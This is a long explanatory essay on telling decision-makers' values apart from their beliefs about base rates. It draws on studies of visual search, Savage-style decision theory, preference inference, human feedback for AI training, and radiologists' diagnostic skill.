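*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combines 62 comparisons from 29 papers. Each compared a condition in which 40% to 60% of trials had a target with one in which 1% to 30% did. When targets were rarer, people's cutoff for reporting one was higher by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, but their ability to tell targets from other things did not reliably change. The cutoff shifted more when the base rates differed more, and the researchers found no reliable difference between professionals and novices.

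The true average shift may be smaller, because small studies tended to report the largest shifts. The researchers also had to leave out more than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons for lack of data. An average in standard deviations doesn't show whether people shifted their thresholds as far as they should have.

In experiments where people learned after every trial whether they had been right, the shift was about one standard deviation larger than in experiments without feedback. Caruso and colleagues suggest that constant feedback makes it obvious how rare the targets are. Laboratory studies may therefore exaggerate the effect in workplaces where people seldom find out whether they were right.

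Efforts to reduce the effect also suggest that beliefs about the base rate matter. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including slower responses and searching in pairs, and only one raised the share of rare targets found. That remedy was to insert short bursts of trials with common targets and feedback between long stretches of trials with rare targets and no feedback. Participants apparently kept expecting the higher base rate after each burst. They also made more false alarms, as one would expect from a lower cutoff.

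Payoffs can also help people find rare targets. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets faster and more accurately when targets carried unequal rewards than when the rewards were equal. But when reward and base rate favored different targets, the base rate had the stronger effect, which fits the finding that people respond less to payoffs than to base rates.

Some misses have causes other than a higher cutoff. A searcher may give up before looking at the target, or may get so used to pressing the "absent" key that they press it too soon. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes the second cause as a partial explanation of the effect. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026), a study of 60 people who searched for targets present in 10% or 50% of trials, attributes most misses of rare targets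 to wandering attention. Such lapses should also make people worse at telling targets from other things. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable sign of that, though their estimate doesn't rule out a small decline. If lapses cause the misses, an observer who infers a person's values from them will underestimate how much that person worries about missing a target.

### Widening a category when its members become rare

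Sometimes people respond to rarity in the opposite way. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed 21 students 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each was blue. For some students, blue dots became rarer after the first 200 trials. By the last 200, these students were calling dots blue that they had earlier judged not to be blue. Students who saw the same mix of colors throughout did not change their judgments.

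The effect persisted when the researchers warned participants that blue dots would definitely become rarer, told them to be consistent, or paid them to follow that instruction. It reversed when blue dots became more common. Results were similar with more complex categories. In a series of 800 computer-generated faces, participants began to see harmless faces as threatening when threatening ones became rare. In a series of 240 research proposals, they rejected more of the ethically ambiguous ones when clearly unethical ones became rare.

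Levari and colleagues explain this by saying that people judge each case against others they have recently seen, so a purplish dot looks bluer among purple dots. They suggest this may be one reason people who work to reduce a social problem can fail to notice their own success.

Feedback explains much of the apparent contradiction between the low-prevalence effect and this widening. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* describes a 2021 experiment by Lyu and colleagues with colored dots. When blue dots became rare, participants called fewer ambiguous dots blue if they received feedback and more if they didn't. Caruso and colleagues suggest that people without feedback who keep answering "no" begin to doubt their idea of what they are looking for.

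The widening is less reliable in practical tasks. Caruso and colleagues report that it was weak when people judged skin lesions. When novices and experts looked for cancerous blood cells without feedback, neither group's cutoff moved reliably in either direction. A study of road hazards also found no widening.

Replications and extensions have had mixed results. Ammalainen and Eppinger, in *Confidence in Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, note that people who see fewer overweight bodies begin to judge some average bodies as overweight, but that some people, particularly older adults, don't show the effect. Clearer Thinking, an organisation that repeats published psychology experiments, failed to reproduce the main result of a study of body judgments. It says this was probably due to its own design, which in one condition rarely showed the bodies most likely to reveal the effect. *Prevalence-Induced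 Concept Change* points to other findings that social context affects whether people's concepts widen.

### Three explanations for the same decisions

Suppose a doctor moves from the clinic where 20% of people are ill to the one where 2% are, and still treats people with middle results, although the formula requires a stricter cutoff for c = 0.1. The doctor may be doing this on purpose because they now think a miss is at least 41 times as bad as a false alarm. They may not have noticed that the illness is rarer. Or they may have started counting milder cases as illness. Of 1,000 people at the new clinic, 251 have a middle result, and 6 of these are ill. If the doctor also counts 20 of the others as mild cases, then 26 of the 251, or 10.4%, are ill by the doctor's definition, just above their treatment threshold of 10%.

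| What has changed | Chance of illness after a middle result, as the doctor sees it | What would lead the doctor to stop treating middle results |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor thinks misses are worse than before | 2.4% | A change in the costs of errors |
| Nothing: the doctor still believes the old base rate | 23.1% | Learning the new base rate |
| The doctor counts milder cases as illness | 10.4% | Agreeing on a stricter definition |

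A record of test results and treatments is the same under all three explanations. Feedback alone may not distinguish the last two, because a doctor who is told each patient's official diagnosis learns both how common the illness is and what counts as having it.

The experiment with colored dots offers better clues. Participants knew that blue dots would become rarer and still called more of the ambiguous ones blue, so an outdated belief is an unlikely explanation. Such a belief would also have left their judgments unchanged, not shifted them towards blue. A change in payoffs is also unlikely, since the effect persisted among people who were paid to stay consistent. A comparable test for the doctor would be to present complete records of patients whose condition is no longer in doubt and ask which were ill. The doctor's view of the costs and the base rate shouldn't affect the answers, but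 a wider idea of illness would.

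## Separating values from beliefs about base rates

The doctor who keeps treating patients with middle test results after an illness becomes rare could be acting on different values or on an outdated belief, and more records of the same kind won't show which. Assuming the doctor is perfectly rational won't help either, because other combinations of values and beliefs would always produce the same decisions.

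Consider two doctors at the clinic where 20% of people are ill. Ames, the doctor in the three-result example, thinks a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm (c = 0.1) and correctly believes that 20% of people there are ill. Bell thinks the two errors are equally bad (c = 0.5) but believes that 69% are ill. With q for the believed base rate, and F and M again for the costs of a false alarm and a miss, a rational doctor treats a patient whose result has likelihood ratio L when

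L × (M/F) × q/(1 − q) ≥ 1.

This rule depends on the doctor's values and beliefs only through the product of two numbers, which are how many times as bad a miss is as a false alarm, M/F, and the believed prior odds, q/(1 − q). The product is 9 × 1/4 = 2.25 for Ames and 1 × 9/4 = 2.25 for Bell. Both therefore treat when the likelihood ratio is at least 1/2.25, or about 0.44, which includes middle and high results. They would also agree about every patient on any other test, however fine its scale. A doctor who believes that 2% of people are ill and thinks a miss is 110 times as bad as a false alarm would agree with them too, because the product is again about 2.25.

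The difference matters when someone uses the inferred values with a correct base rate. Software that assumes Bell's beliefs are accurate will infer that c is 0.1 and recommend treating patients with middle results, who have a 23% chance of illness. By Bell's own values, nobody with less than a 50% chance of illness should have the treatment.

### What bets reveal about beliefs

Decision theorists faced a more general version of this problem when they tried to infer people's beliefs from their bets. In Leonard Savage's 1954 theory, a person chooses between acts, each of which assigns a consequence to every possible state of the world. A person whose preferences satisfy certain postulates chooses as if they were maximizing expected utility, with a single set of probabilities and a single utility function. Treating those probabilities as the person's beliefs is justified only if each consequence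 is worth the same to the person whichever state occurs, an assumption economists call state-independent utility.

Tsakas (2025), in *Belief identification by proxy*, sets out the algebra. Let μ(s) be the probability that a person gives to state s, and let uₛ(x) be the utility of consequence x in that state. Now take any other probabilities μ̃ that leave every state possible, and define new utilities

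ũₛ(x) = [μ(s)/μ̃(s)] × uₛ(x).

Multiplying ũₛ by μ̃(s) gives back μ(s)uₛ(x), so every act has the same expected utility as before and the person's choices fit both descriptions. For example, changing Ames's believed base rate from 20% to 69% multiplies the loss from a miss by 0.20/0.69 and the loss from a false alarm by 0.80/0.31. Losses of 9 and 1 both become about 2.6, which makes the errors equally bad, as they are for Bell.

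The best-known example comes from letters between Savage and Robert Aumann. *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (Tsakas, 2022) gives a version in which a paralyzed man's wife privately thinks he has a 10% chance of recovering. She would enjoy money far more if he recovered and they could spend it together. She will pay at most $10,000 for insurance that pays out $100,000 if he stays paralyzed. An observer who assumes that money is worth the same to her in both cases will conclude that she gives him a 90% chance of recovery. But at that price she loses $10,000 if he recovers and gains $90,000 if he doesn't, so her true belief of 10% fits her choice if a dollar is worth 81 times as much to her when he recovers (0.1 × 10 × 81 = 0.9 × 90). Savage admitted that the problem was serious, but said he was "willing to live with it until something better comes along".

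Savage's postulates rule out some cases of this kind but not others. Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, imagines a Mr. Smith whose wife is about to have an operation that will either cure or kill her. He thinks the two outcomes are equally likely. Suppose her death would make him more cautious, changing his utility for x dollars from x to √x. He can bet either on the operation failing or on an event that has a 10% chance and can happen only if the operation succeeds. If the prize is $100, he prefers the 10% event, because 0.1 × 100 = 10 is more than 0.5 × √100 = 5. If the prize is $9, he prefers to bet on failure, because 0.5 × √9 = 1.5 is more than 0.1 × 9 = 0.9. His bets seem to reveal contradictory beliefs, which violates one of the postulates, so an observer can at least see that something is wrong.

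The observer gets no such warning if Mr. Smith would enjoy every dollar half as much after his wife's death. His preferences then satisfy all the postulates, and the observer concludes that he puts the chance of failure at one third when he puts it at one half. If he would no longer care about money at all after her death, the observer concludes that he thinks failure is impossible. According to Baccelli, even when preferences satisfy every postulate, the only safe conclusion about beliefs is that a person who cares which consequence they get in some event must think the event has some chance of happening.

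None of this matters to someone who only wants to predict the same kind of choice again, because all the descriptions make the same predictions. Tsakas points out that it matters when someone wants to use the beliefs for another purpose, such as taking an expert's advice. An observer who infers a doctor's values has a similar problem, but it is harder in one way. For bets, a natural starting point is to assume that money is worth the same in every state. The observer cannot make a similar assumption for treatment, because treatment helps ill people and harms healthy ones, and the observer is trying to learn the ratio of that benefit to that harm.

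### People who may be irrational

Ames and Bell both act rationally on what they believe. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer can learn without assuming such rationality. They describe a person by a reward function, which scores each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns a reward function into behavior. The planner contains all of the person's biases, so a false belief about the base rate would be part of it. They assume the observer knows the environment and exactly what the person would do in every situation, so further observation can't add anything.

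Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward function is compatible with a person's behavior, because it can be paired with a planner that would produce that behavior whatever the person wanted. An observer who assumes nothing about the planner therefore can't rule out any reward function. Drawing on earlier work by Everitt and colleagues, they add that whatever the observer does on the person's behalf, there is some reward function for which the shortfall from the best result is at least half of the worst possible shortfall.

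Scientists often deal with such problems by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the reward function and planner, and find that this favors absurd explanations, such as that the person wants nothing and just behaves this way, that they want to perform exactly the actions they perform, or that they hate those actions and always choose what they hate most. Each of these needs a program only slightly longer than a description of the behavior. No explanation can be much shorter than that, because anyone who has the reward function and planner can easily compute the behavior from them. Simplicity also can't distinguish a sensible explanation from its exact opposite. For example, it can't rule out that a doctor whose patients mostly recover wants to harm them and is very bad at it.

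These results assume that the programming language can express a few basic operations briefly. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that sensible explanations are more complex than the absurd ones, because an account of human bias needs so much detail. For example, people will pay more for goods after seeing an irrelevant high number, and a full account would have to explain why this effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

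Bell is believable, unlike a doctor who hates every treatment they give. Simplicity doesn't clearly favor Ames over Bell either. Ames's believed base rate matches the true one, which makes that explanation simple, but the explanation based on Bell is also simple because Bell considers both errors equally bad. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs what they call normative assumptions about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational behavior, and that observation alone can't supply these. They think people must share some of these assumptions, since we judge each other's motives all the time and often agree. Assuming that doctors know roughly how common an illness is among their patients would rule out Bell, but no record of treatments could confirm that assumption.

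### Watching one person at several base rates

An observer might hope to learn more by following the same doctor from clinic to clinic. To see how much this helps, let logit(x) stand for log[x/(1 − x)], the logarithm of the odds. The doctor's evidence cutoff is then

log cutoff = logit(c) − logit(q).

Suppose that the believed log odds of illness are a + b × logit(π), where π is the true base rate. The number b measures how strongly the doctor's belief responds to the true base rate, and a is a fixed over- or underestimate. A doctor whose beliefs are always accurate has a = 0 and b = 1. Substituting this into the formula gives

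log cutoff = [logit(c) − a] − b × logit(π).

If the observer plots the log cutoff against logit(π), the points lie on a straight line with slope −b. The slope shows how much the doctor's believed base rate changes with the true one. But c appears only in the intercept, logit(c) − a, so observing more clinics cannot separate it from a. Suppose that Bell overestimates the odds of illness ninefold everywhere, so that a = log 9. Where 2% of people are ill, Bell believes that 15.5% are and, like Ames, treats only patients with high results. The two doctors will make the same decisions at every base rate.

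When b is less than 1, estimating c requires an assumption about the base rate at which the doctor's belief is accurate. Suppose a very fine test shows that a doctor's cutoff is 0.22 where 20% of people are ill and 0.78 where 2% are. The prior odds at the two clinics differ by a factor of 12.25, but the cutoffs differ by a factor of only 3.5, the square root of 12.25, so b is 0.5. If the doctor's belief is accurate where half of all people are ill, c is 0.1 and a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm. If it is accurate where 20% are ill, perhaps because the doctor trained there, c is 0.053 and a miss is 18 times as bad. This estimate of b also assumes that the doctor's values are the same at both clinics. If beds are scarcer where the illness is rare, for example, part of the difference in cutoffs reflects a change in c.

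With a coarse test, even b is hard to estimate. A doctor who treats middle and high results at a base rate of 20%, but only high results at 2%, could have any b between 0 and about 1.8. Finding the base rates at which the doctor begins to treat high results and middle results would be more informative. The likelihood ratios of these results differ by a factor of 10, so the prior odds at those two base rates should also differ by a factor of 10 if b is 1, but by a factor of 100 if b is 0.5.

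Researchers have studied similar designs in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behavior in tasks with many steps. Armstrong and Mindermann describe work by Amin and Singh (2016), who distinguish two reasons why behavior may not determine a reward function. The first is that adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying every reward by the same positive number, doesn't change which behavior is best. This is harmless because it doesn't change what the person prefers either. The second is that many reward functions can make the same behavior optimal in one environment. An observer can overcome this by watching the person behave optimally in a class of environments that includes every possible rule for how actions lead to outcomes.

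But people can behave optimally in each environment only if they know its rules. A doctor would have to know each clinic's base rate, in which case a = 0 and b = 1, and varying the base rate does narrow down c. Armstrong and Mindermann emphasize that observing someone in more environments can't resolve the ambiguity that comes from irrationality. All the environments can be treated as a single large one, in which each situation includes which of the original environments the person is in. Their theorem then applies to the large environment just as it did to a small one.

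### Asking, telling and paying

Other kinds of evidence do separate Ames from Bell. The table compares how the two doctors would respond at the clinic where 20% of people are ill. For the row about penalties, suppose each doctor thinks a false alarm is as bad as losing $100.

| What the observer does | Ames (c = 0.1, believes 20%) | Bell (c = 0.5, believes 69%) |
|---|---|---|
| Watches the doctor's decisions | Treats middle and high results | Treats middle and high results |
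| Asks how likely illness is after a middle result | 23% | 73% |
| Tells the doctor that 20% of people are ill | Still treats middle and high results | Treats only high results |
| Raises a penalty for misses until the doctor treats low results | Needs $1,900 | Needs $211 |
| Presents a patient with a stated 30% chance of illness | Treats | Doesn't treat |

Asking for probabilities is the most direct approach, but any error in the answers carries over to the inferred values. Suppose Ames acts on accurate beliefs but overstates the probabilities when asked, giving 50% for a middle result and 11% for a low one. The observer will conclude that c is between 11% and 50%, which excludes the true value. Stated probabilities may reflect values as well as beliefs, as some participants' confidence ratings did in the tilt experiment. Baccelli notes that economists prefer to infer beliefs from choices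 partly because they want the beliefs people are ready to act on, which may differ from the ones people state.

Paying people for accurate answers doesn't always elicit their true beliefs. Under a common scheme, the quadratic scoring rule, a person receives a fixed sum minus a penalty that grows with the square of the error in their stated probability. Tsakas shows that this elicits honest answers from someone who wants to maximize expected winnings, but not from the wife of the paralyzed man. She does best by reporting a 90% chance of recovery although she believes it is 10%, because she would enjoy the money far more if he recovered. This is probably a minor problem for doctors, to whom a few dollars are worth about the same whether or not a stranger turns out to be ill.

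Telling doctors the base rate works if they believe it and use it. Bell would then raise the cutoff from 0.44 to 4 and stop treating middle results, and the observer would learn that c is higher than the earlier decisions suggested. If the doctor's decisions don't change, the observer can't tell whether the doctor ignored the figure or already knew it. This is a serious weakness, since people often make little use of base rates they read in a summary. The observer could give the doctor the correct figures for several clinics and see whether the cutoff moves. That would show how strongly the doctor responds to stated figures, but the observer still wouldn't know a for a doctor who thinks official statistics always miss half the cases.

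Payments can separate values from beliefs if the observer varies the cost of misses as well as the cost of false alarms. Let k be an added fee for each false alarm and m an added penalty for each miss. The doctor's cutoff becomes

cutoff = [(F + k)/(M + m)] × [(1 − q)/q].

Suppose the observer knows from a finer test that, without any payments, both doctors treat when the likelihood ratio is above 0.44. A doctor will stop treating middle results, which have a likelihood ratio of 1.2, only if the cost of a false alarm rises by a factor of 2.7. Ames and Bell both stop when the fee reaches $170, so the observer learns that each thinks a false alarm is as bad as losing $100, but still can't tell them apart. A doctor will start treating low results, which have a likelihood ratio of 0.14, only if the cost of a miss rises by a factor of 3.1. A penalty of $211 is enough for Bell, which implies that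 Bell thinks a miss is as bad as losing $100. Ames needs a penalty of $1,900, which implies that Ames thinks a miss is as bad as losing $900. Once the observer knows both costs for a doctor, they can use the cutoff to calculate the base rate that doctor believes.

This design assumes that a dollar is worth the same to the doctor whether the patient is ill or healthy, which is state-independent utility again, but only for money. *A Separation of Utility and Beliefs Through Betting Consistency* proposes a check on measurements of utility. The experimenter has people bet on an event and finds an outcome that they value halfway between two others, then tests whether the same outcome is still halfway when they bet on a different event. The check would detect the difference if Mr. Smith became more cautious after his wife's death, but not if he only enjoyed every dollar half as much, because halving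 all the utilities doesn't change which outcome is halfway.

Researchers would have to use simulated patients, because nobody should fine doctors for real treatment decisions to find out what they value. Participants in laboratory experiments often respond too weakly to payoffs, but that need not distort c. If doctors treat every dollar as 50 cents, the observer will overestimate the costs of both errors by a factor of two but still get their ratio right. The estimate of c will be wrong if doctors respond more strongly to fees for false alarms than to penalties for misses.

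If the observer states the probability of illness for each case, the doctor's own belief about the base rate is not needed. The observer asks whether the doctor would treat a patient with a 50% chance of illness, then 25%, and so on. If each question halves the remaining range, seven consistent answers will locate c to within 1 percentage point. The observer can then infer the base rate the doctor believes by comparing c with the cutoff the doctor uses in the clinic. Karni and colleagues used a similar idea in 1983, asking what people would choose if the states had specified probabilities. Tsakas objects that such choices are hypothetical and the method is cumbersome. Baccelli accepts that the choices are hypothetical and argues that any complete solution to the problem must use preferences that go beyond actual choices.

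The main worry is that people may decide differently about described cases than about real ones, which Laidlaw and Russell mention as the description-experience gap. A doctor may also replace the stated figure with their own impression of the patient. Or they may become more willing to decide just because they were given a number, as did the language models that Yamin and colleagues tested.

### Indirect evidence about beliefs

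Decision theorists have looked for evidence about people's beliefs that doesn't depend on how much they care about the outcome. Drèze's 1961 approach uses cases where the person can make one state more likely. If a wife could pay for treatment that improved her husband's chances, we could infer from the amount she would pay how much she prefers that he recover. This doesn't work for facts that are already settled, such as whether a patient in the waiting room is ill. In *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, Baccelli (2019) disputes the common view that beliefs and values can be separated only when the person can influence what happens.

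Tsakas proposes asking about a proxy, something related to the state that the person doesn't care about once they know the state. Suppose the paralyzed man has a 50% chance of receiving an experimental drug in a trial, and otherwise gets a placebo. His wife cares a lot whether he recovers, but once she knows whether he has, she doesn't care whether he took the drug. Within each outcome, a dollar is therefore worth the same to her whichever treatment he had, so ordinary methods can elicit honest answers. Suppose she says there is an 80% chance he took the drug if he recovers and a 40% chance if he doesn't. These answers fit the known 50% only if she gives him a 25% chance of recovery overall, since 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.5. The chance that he gets the placebo and recovers is then 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05. Dividing this by the 0.5 chance of getting the placebo gives 10%, her belief about his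 chance of recovery without the drug.

The method requires four conditions. The person must have no stake in the proxy once they know the state, and must accept the announced probability of the proxy. In some case, here the placebo, the proxy must leave their original belief unchanged. They must also believe that the proxy and the state are related. Only the last condition can be tested with choices, and only if the first condition holds. Tsakas compares the approach to instrumental variables in statistics, which also replace an assumption that is hard to defend with one about a carefully chosen variable. The condition that the person has no stake in the proxy corresponds to the exclusion restriction.

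For Ames and Bell, a suitable proxy might be a harmless gene that half of all people carry and that is more common among people with the illness. An observer would ask each of them how likely a patient is to carry the gene if the patient is ill, and if the patient is healthy. Answers of 74% and 44% imply a believed base rate of 20%, while answers of 54% and 41% imply 69%.

The method would probably fail for rare illnesses, because small errors in the answers would change the inferred base rate too much. Suppose a doctor correctly believes that 2% of people are ill and that 74% of ill people carry the gene. The doctor's answer for healthy people should be 49.5%. If the doctor rounds it up to 50%, the observer will infer a believed base rate of zero, and if the doctor rounds down to 49%, the observer will infer 4%. The doctor's answers must also be consistent with each other under the rules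 of probability, though Tsakas suggests using additional data to correct for known departures from Bayes' rule.

In *Bayesian Identification* (2019), Lu infers both beliefs and state-dependent utilities from how often people make each choice as their information varies. If the observer knows how informative the signals are, one set of choices is enough. Otherwise the observer needs two sets, one made with strictly better information than the other. UC Irvine's *Bayesian Theory of State Dependent Utilities* (2016) summarizes an earlier version of the theory, which assumes that people update their beliefs by Bayes' rule and that signals change their beliefs but not their tastes. Lu mentions hiring, loan approvals and medical advice as applications. Tsakas objects that the method needs many independent decisions, so it can't reveal what somebody believes about a single event.

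A clinic makes plenty of decisions, but Lu's method would not catch Bell's mistake. As Tsakas describes it, the method uses the frequency of choices to estimate how often each signal occurs. Both Ames and Bell treat 42% of patients. Since 90% of ill people and 30% of healthy people have middle or high results, that share implies a base rate of 20%. This is the true base rate and the one Ames believes, but Bell believes it is 69%. The inference is valid only for people who expect each result about as often as it really occurs. Bell should expect 72% of patients to have a middle or high result, so a doctor might not hold Bell's belief for long without noticing that something was wrong.

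### Human feedback for AI systems

Beliefs and values also get mixed up when researchers train AI systems on human judgments. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of short recordings of a system's behavior, and the system learns a reward function from their choices. But people may prefer a recording because of what happens in it or because of what they expect to happen next. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, give the example of a robot that moves on a grid and should reach a treasure as quickly as possible. In one recording, the robot takes two steps and ends nearer the treasure. In the other, it takes one step to the left edge of the grid. Most people would prefer the longer recording, but someone with the same goal who thinks the robot can leave the grid on the left and reappear on the right would prefer the shorter one.

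Marklund and Van Roy model these choices by giving each recording a score with two parts:

score = (sum of the rewards for each step) + V(final state).

V is the person's estimate of the reward still to come, which may be wrong. The most common model leaves V out. Another model scores each action against the best one available, which requires assuming that the person knows which action is best. If the person wrongly believes that the grid wraps around, the system may infer that they value moving to the left-hand edge for its own sake.

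Their main theorem has two premises. The first is that some reward function expresses the person's preferences between endless futures. The second is that the person prefers one recording to another exactly when they prefer the future they imagine following it, and that where this future starts doesn't affect the share of time they expect the system to spend in each state in the long run. If both premises hold, and rewards and V together fit all of the person's choices between recordings, then those rewards rank futures as the person does, even if the person's beliefs are false.

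Marklund and Van Roy tested the method on two simulated people who both wanted a robot to reach the top right corner of a five-by-five grid. One of them wrongly believed the robot could pass through walls and come out on the other side. The two made different choices, but the method recovered the same reward function from each. After roughly 15,000 comparisons, the average error was about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Learning was slower when expected future rewards had more influence on the choices, and faster when both recordings in a comparison ended in the same state.

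The last finding helps explain why values can be separated from beliefs here but not in a doctor's treatment decisions. In this model, belief is a separate term that depends only on the final state. If two recordings end in the same state, that term cancels out and the choice depends only on rewards. In a treatment decision, the doctor's belief multiplies the harm of each error, so it never cancels. A closer analogy would be to show doctors finished cases, where it is known who was ill, and ask whether one missed illness is worse than, say, five needless treatments. The base rate shouldn't affect the answer, though the worry about choices made from descriptions applies to such questions too.

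The separation can still fail. Marklund and Van Roy show that even their own method learns the wrong rewards if people compare each action with one they wrongly believe is best. They also assume that people can see everything in a recording that matters to them, which may not be true for complicated tasks.

People may also judge behavior by what they think the system is capable of. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) describes a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. The short road is better for a car that drives perfectly but worse for one that makes mistakes. If people wrongly assume the car will drive perfectly after training, their preferences may teach it to take the short road, where it could drive off the cliff.

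Dandekar and colleagues model people as judging each action by how well they expect the system to behave afterwards. Let δ be the largest difference between a person's estimate of an action's value and the estimate that would lead to the best training result. They prove that such errors reduce the trained system's expected total reward by at most δ/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight on each step's reward relative to the step before. With γ = 0.9, the loss is at most 10δ. They assume that people's preferences contain no random noise and that the system learns a separate response to each situation.

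Simulations in a small grid with cliffs mostly supported the idea that accurate beliefs are best. When the agent moved at random half the time, preferences based on the correct rate led to an average reward of −7.36, compared with −8.45 for preferences based on the assumption that it never moved at random. But when it moved at random only 10% of the time, preferences based on that assumption did better, with a reward of 3.11 compared with 1.47 for preferences based on the correct rate.

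Dandekar and colleagues then tested whether changing people's beliefs changes their preferences. They randomly assigned 259 people to three groups. One group saw a video of a simulated car that obeyed traffic laws and safely overtook a slower car, another saw the car drift across lanes and crash into obstacles, and the third saw no introductory video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of recordings. All showed legal driving, but one car in each pair drove faster and left less room for error. Removing people who failed attention checks and balancing the groups left 46 people in each. The researchers averaged each person's answers, counting only those given with extremely high confidence.

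People who saw a video of the car crashing preferred the more cautious driving more strongly than people who saw it drive well (p = 0.015 after correction for multiple comparisons). The effect was small. In a random pair with one person from each group, the person who saw the crash was 31 percentage points more likely than the other to have the stronger preference for caution. Neither group differed significantly from people who saw no video. The researchers dropped more than 40% of the participants and all the less confident answers, so the size of the effect among ordinary raters is uncertain.

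Dandekar and colleagues checked whether the videos had changed people's beliefs by asking the two groups that saw a video which skills the car still needed to learn. GPT-4, a language model, rated how safe each answer made the car sound, and the ratings were lower among people who had seen the crash. This is good evidence that the videos changed beliefs, but it doesn't show that values stayed the same. Watching a car crash may also remind people how bad crashes are, and a change in either beliefs or values would make them prefer cautious driving. The beliefs in both studies also differ from those of Ames and Bell. Participants judged how well one car would drive, and the simulated people in Marklund and Van Roy's grid predicted future rewards. Neither study measured what people believe about how common a condition is, or how such a belief affects the errors they are willing to risk.

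## Estimates from radiologists, judges and police

Researchers can help separate people's values from their beliefs by asking them about described cases or by attaching payments to their errors. But researchers who study hospitals, courts and police forces usually have only records of what somebody decided, some facts about each case and, for some cases, how things turned out. Economists and statisticians have still learned something about values from such records by using assumptions in place of the missing evidence.

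Records of real decisions also pose two difficulties that the example of Ames and Bell left out. People differ in how well they read the evidence, which can look like a difference in values. The decision also often prevents anyone from learning the truth. When a judge jails a defendant until trial, for example, nobody learns whether the defendant would have come to court if released.

### Radiologists who differ in skill

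Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2019), in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, started with 5.5 million chest X-rays from emergency departments of the US Veterans Health Administration. After exclusions, they had about 4.7 million X-rays and 3,199 radiologists. For each radiologist, they calculated a diagnosis rate, which is the share of patients diagnosed with pneumonia, and a miss rate, which is the share of patients who left without that diagnosis and turned out to have pneumonia within ten days. They could not observe false alarms, because once patients have taken antibiotics it is often impossible to tell whether they ever had pneumonia.

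The hospitals typically give each X-ray to whichever radiologist is on call, so at a given place and time it is largely chance who reads it. Every radiologist there should therefore see the same share of patients with pneumonia. If this base rate is π, and a radiologist has a diagnosis rate P and a miss rate N, then

share correctly diagnosed = π − N,

share wrongly diagnosed = P − (π − N).

In the three-result example, Ames treats 42% of all patients and misses 2%. The base rate is 20%, so Ames correctly treats 18% and needlessly treats 24%.

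Equally skilled doctors with different values make different tradeoffs between misses and treatments. If Ames became more reluctant and treated only patients with high results, the share treated would fall from 42% to 16%, and the share missed would rise from 2% to 8%. The ratio of added misses to treatments avoided, 6/26 or 23.1%, is the posterior probability of illness given a middle result, because only patients with middle results lose their treatment. Such a ratio is always the share of ill people in some group, so it can't be negative, and a doctor who diagnoses more patients than an equally skilled colleague can't also miss more.

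Yet the radiologists who diagnosed more patients also missed more cases. For each additional percentage point in the diagnosis rate, the miss rate was 0.29 points higher. Differences between their patients probably don't explain this. The increase was 0.34 points in the 44 of 104 local hospital groups where the researchers found no sign that patients' ages differed between radiologists, and where other characteristics were also closely balanced. The radiologists must therefore have differed in skill.

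Ignoring these differences can lead to absurd conclusions. Economists often use the random assignment of cases to decision-makers to estimate a decision's effects. *Examiner and Judge Designs in Economics* (Chyn, Frandsen and Leslie, 2025) explains this method for practitioners. The standard version assumes, in effect, that all the decision-makers rank cases in the same order. Applied to these X-rays, it would imply that diagnosing pneumonia and prescribing antibiotics makes a patient more likely to come back with pneumonia.

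An observer could estimate a radiologist's values from the number of misses that radiologist would avoid by diagnosing a few more patients. The share of ill people among those extra patients is the radiologist's probability threshold, and so an estimate of c. But the records contain only one diagnosis rate and one miss rate for each radiologist, so Chan and colleagues use a model to estimate how misses would change with more diagnoses.

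In the model, the severity of patients' conditions follows a bell curve, and everyone above a certain severity, v, has pneumonia. The radiologist sees a noisy version of the severity. Skill, α, is the correlation between what the radiologist sees and the truth. The best rule is to diagnose whenever the observed severity is above

τ = [v − √(1 − α²) × Φ⁻¹(1 − c)] / α,

where Φ⁻¹(1 − c) is the point on the standard bell curve with a share 1 − c of the population below it. The diagnosis rate and the miss rate together determine α and c. The researchers also assume that about a third of the X-rays had nothing to do with pneumonia (a doctor might have suspected a broken rib), and that 2.6% of the other patients who didn't have pneumonia developed it after the X-ray.

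On average, the radiologists acted as if a miss were 6.71 times as bad as a false alarm, which puts c at about 13%. The standard error is 1.7, so an average of 4 or 9 is also compatible with the data. The ratio varied fairly little, from 5.60 at the 10th percentile of radiologists to 7.91 at the 90th. Skill ranged from 0.76 to 0.93. If all the radiologists had average skill, diagnosis rates would vary 39% less and miss rates 78% less. If they all had the average ratio instead, diagnosis rates would vary 29% less, and the variation in miss rates would hardly change.

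Given these values, less skilled radiologists should diagnose more patients. With c at 13%, the formula implies that a radiologist with a skill of 0.93 should diagnose 9.5% of the patients who might have pneumonia, and will miss about 0.5%. One with a skill of 0.76 should diagnose 11.8%, and will miss about 1.5%. The less skilled radiologist is unsure about more patients, and a 13% chance of pneumonia is enough to justify a diagnosis. An observer who assumed equal skill might conclude from the higher diagnosis rate that the less skilled radiologist fears misses more.

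Chan and colleagues calculate that making all radiologists use the same cutoff would not help. Training the least skilled quarter up to the 25th percentile would close about 6% of the gap between current results and perfect diagnosis. Combining the judgments of two radiologists would close 35% of the gap, if their errors were independent.

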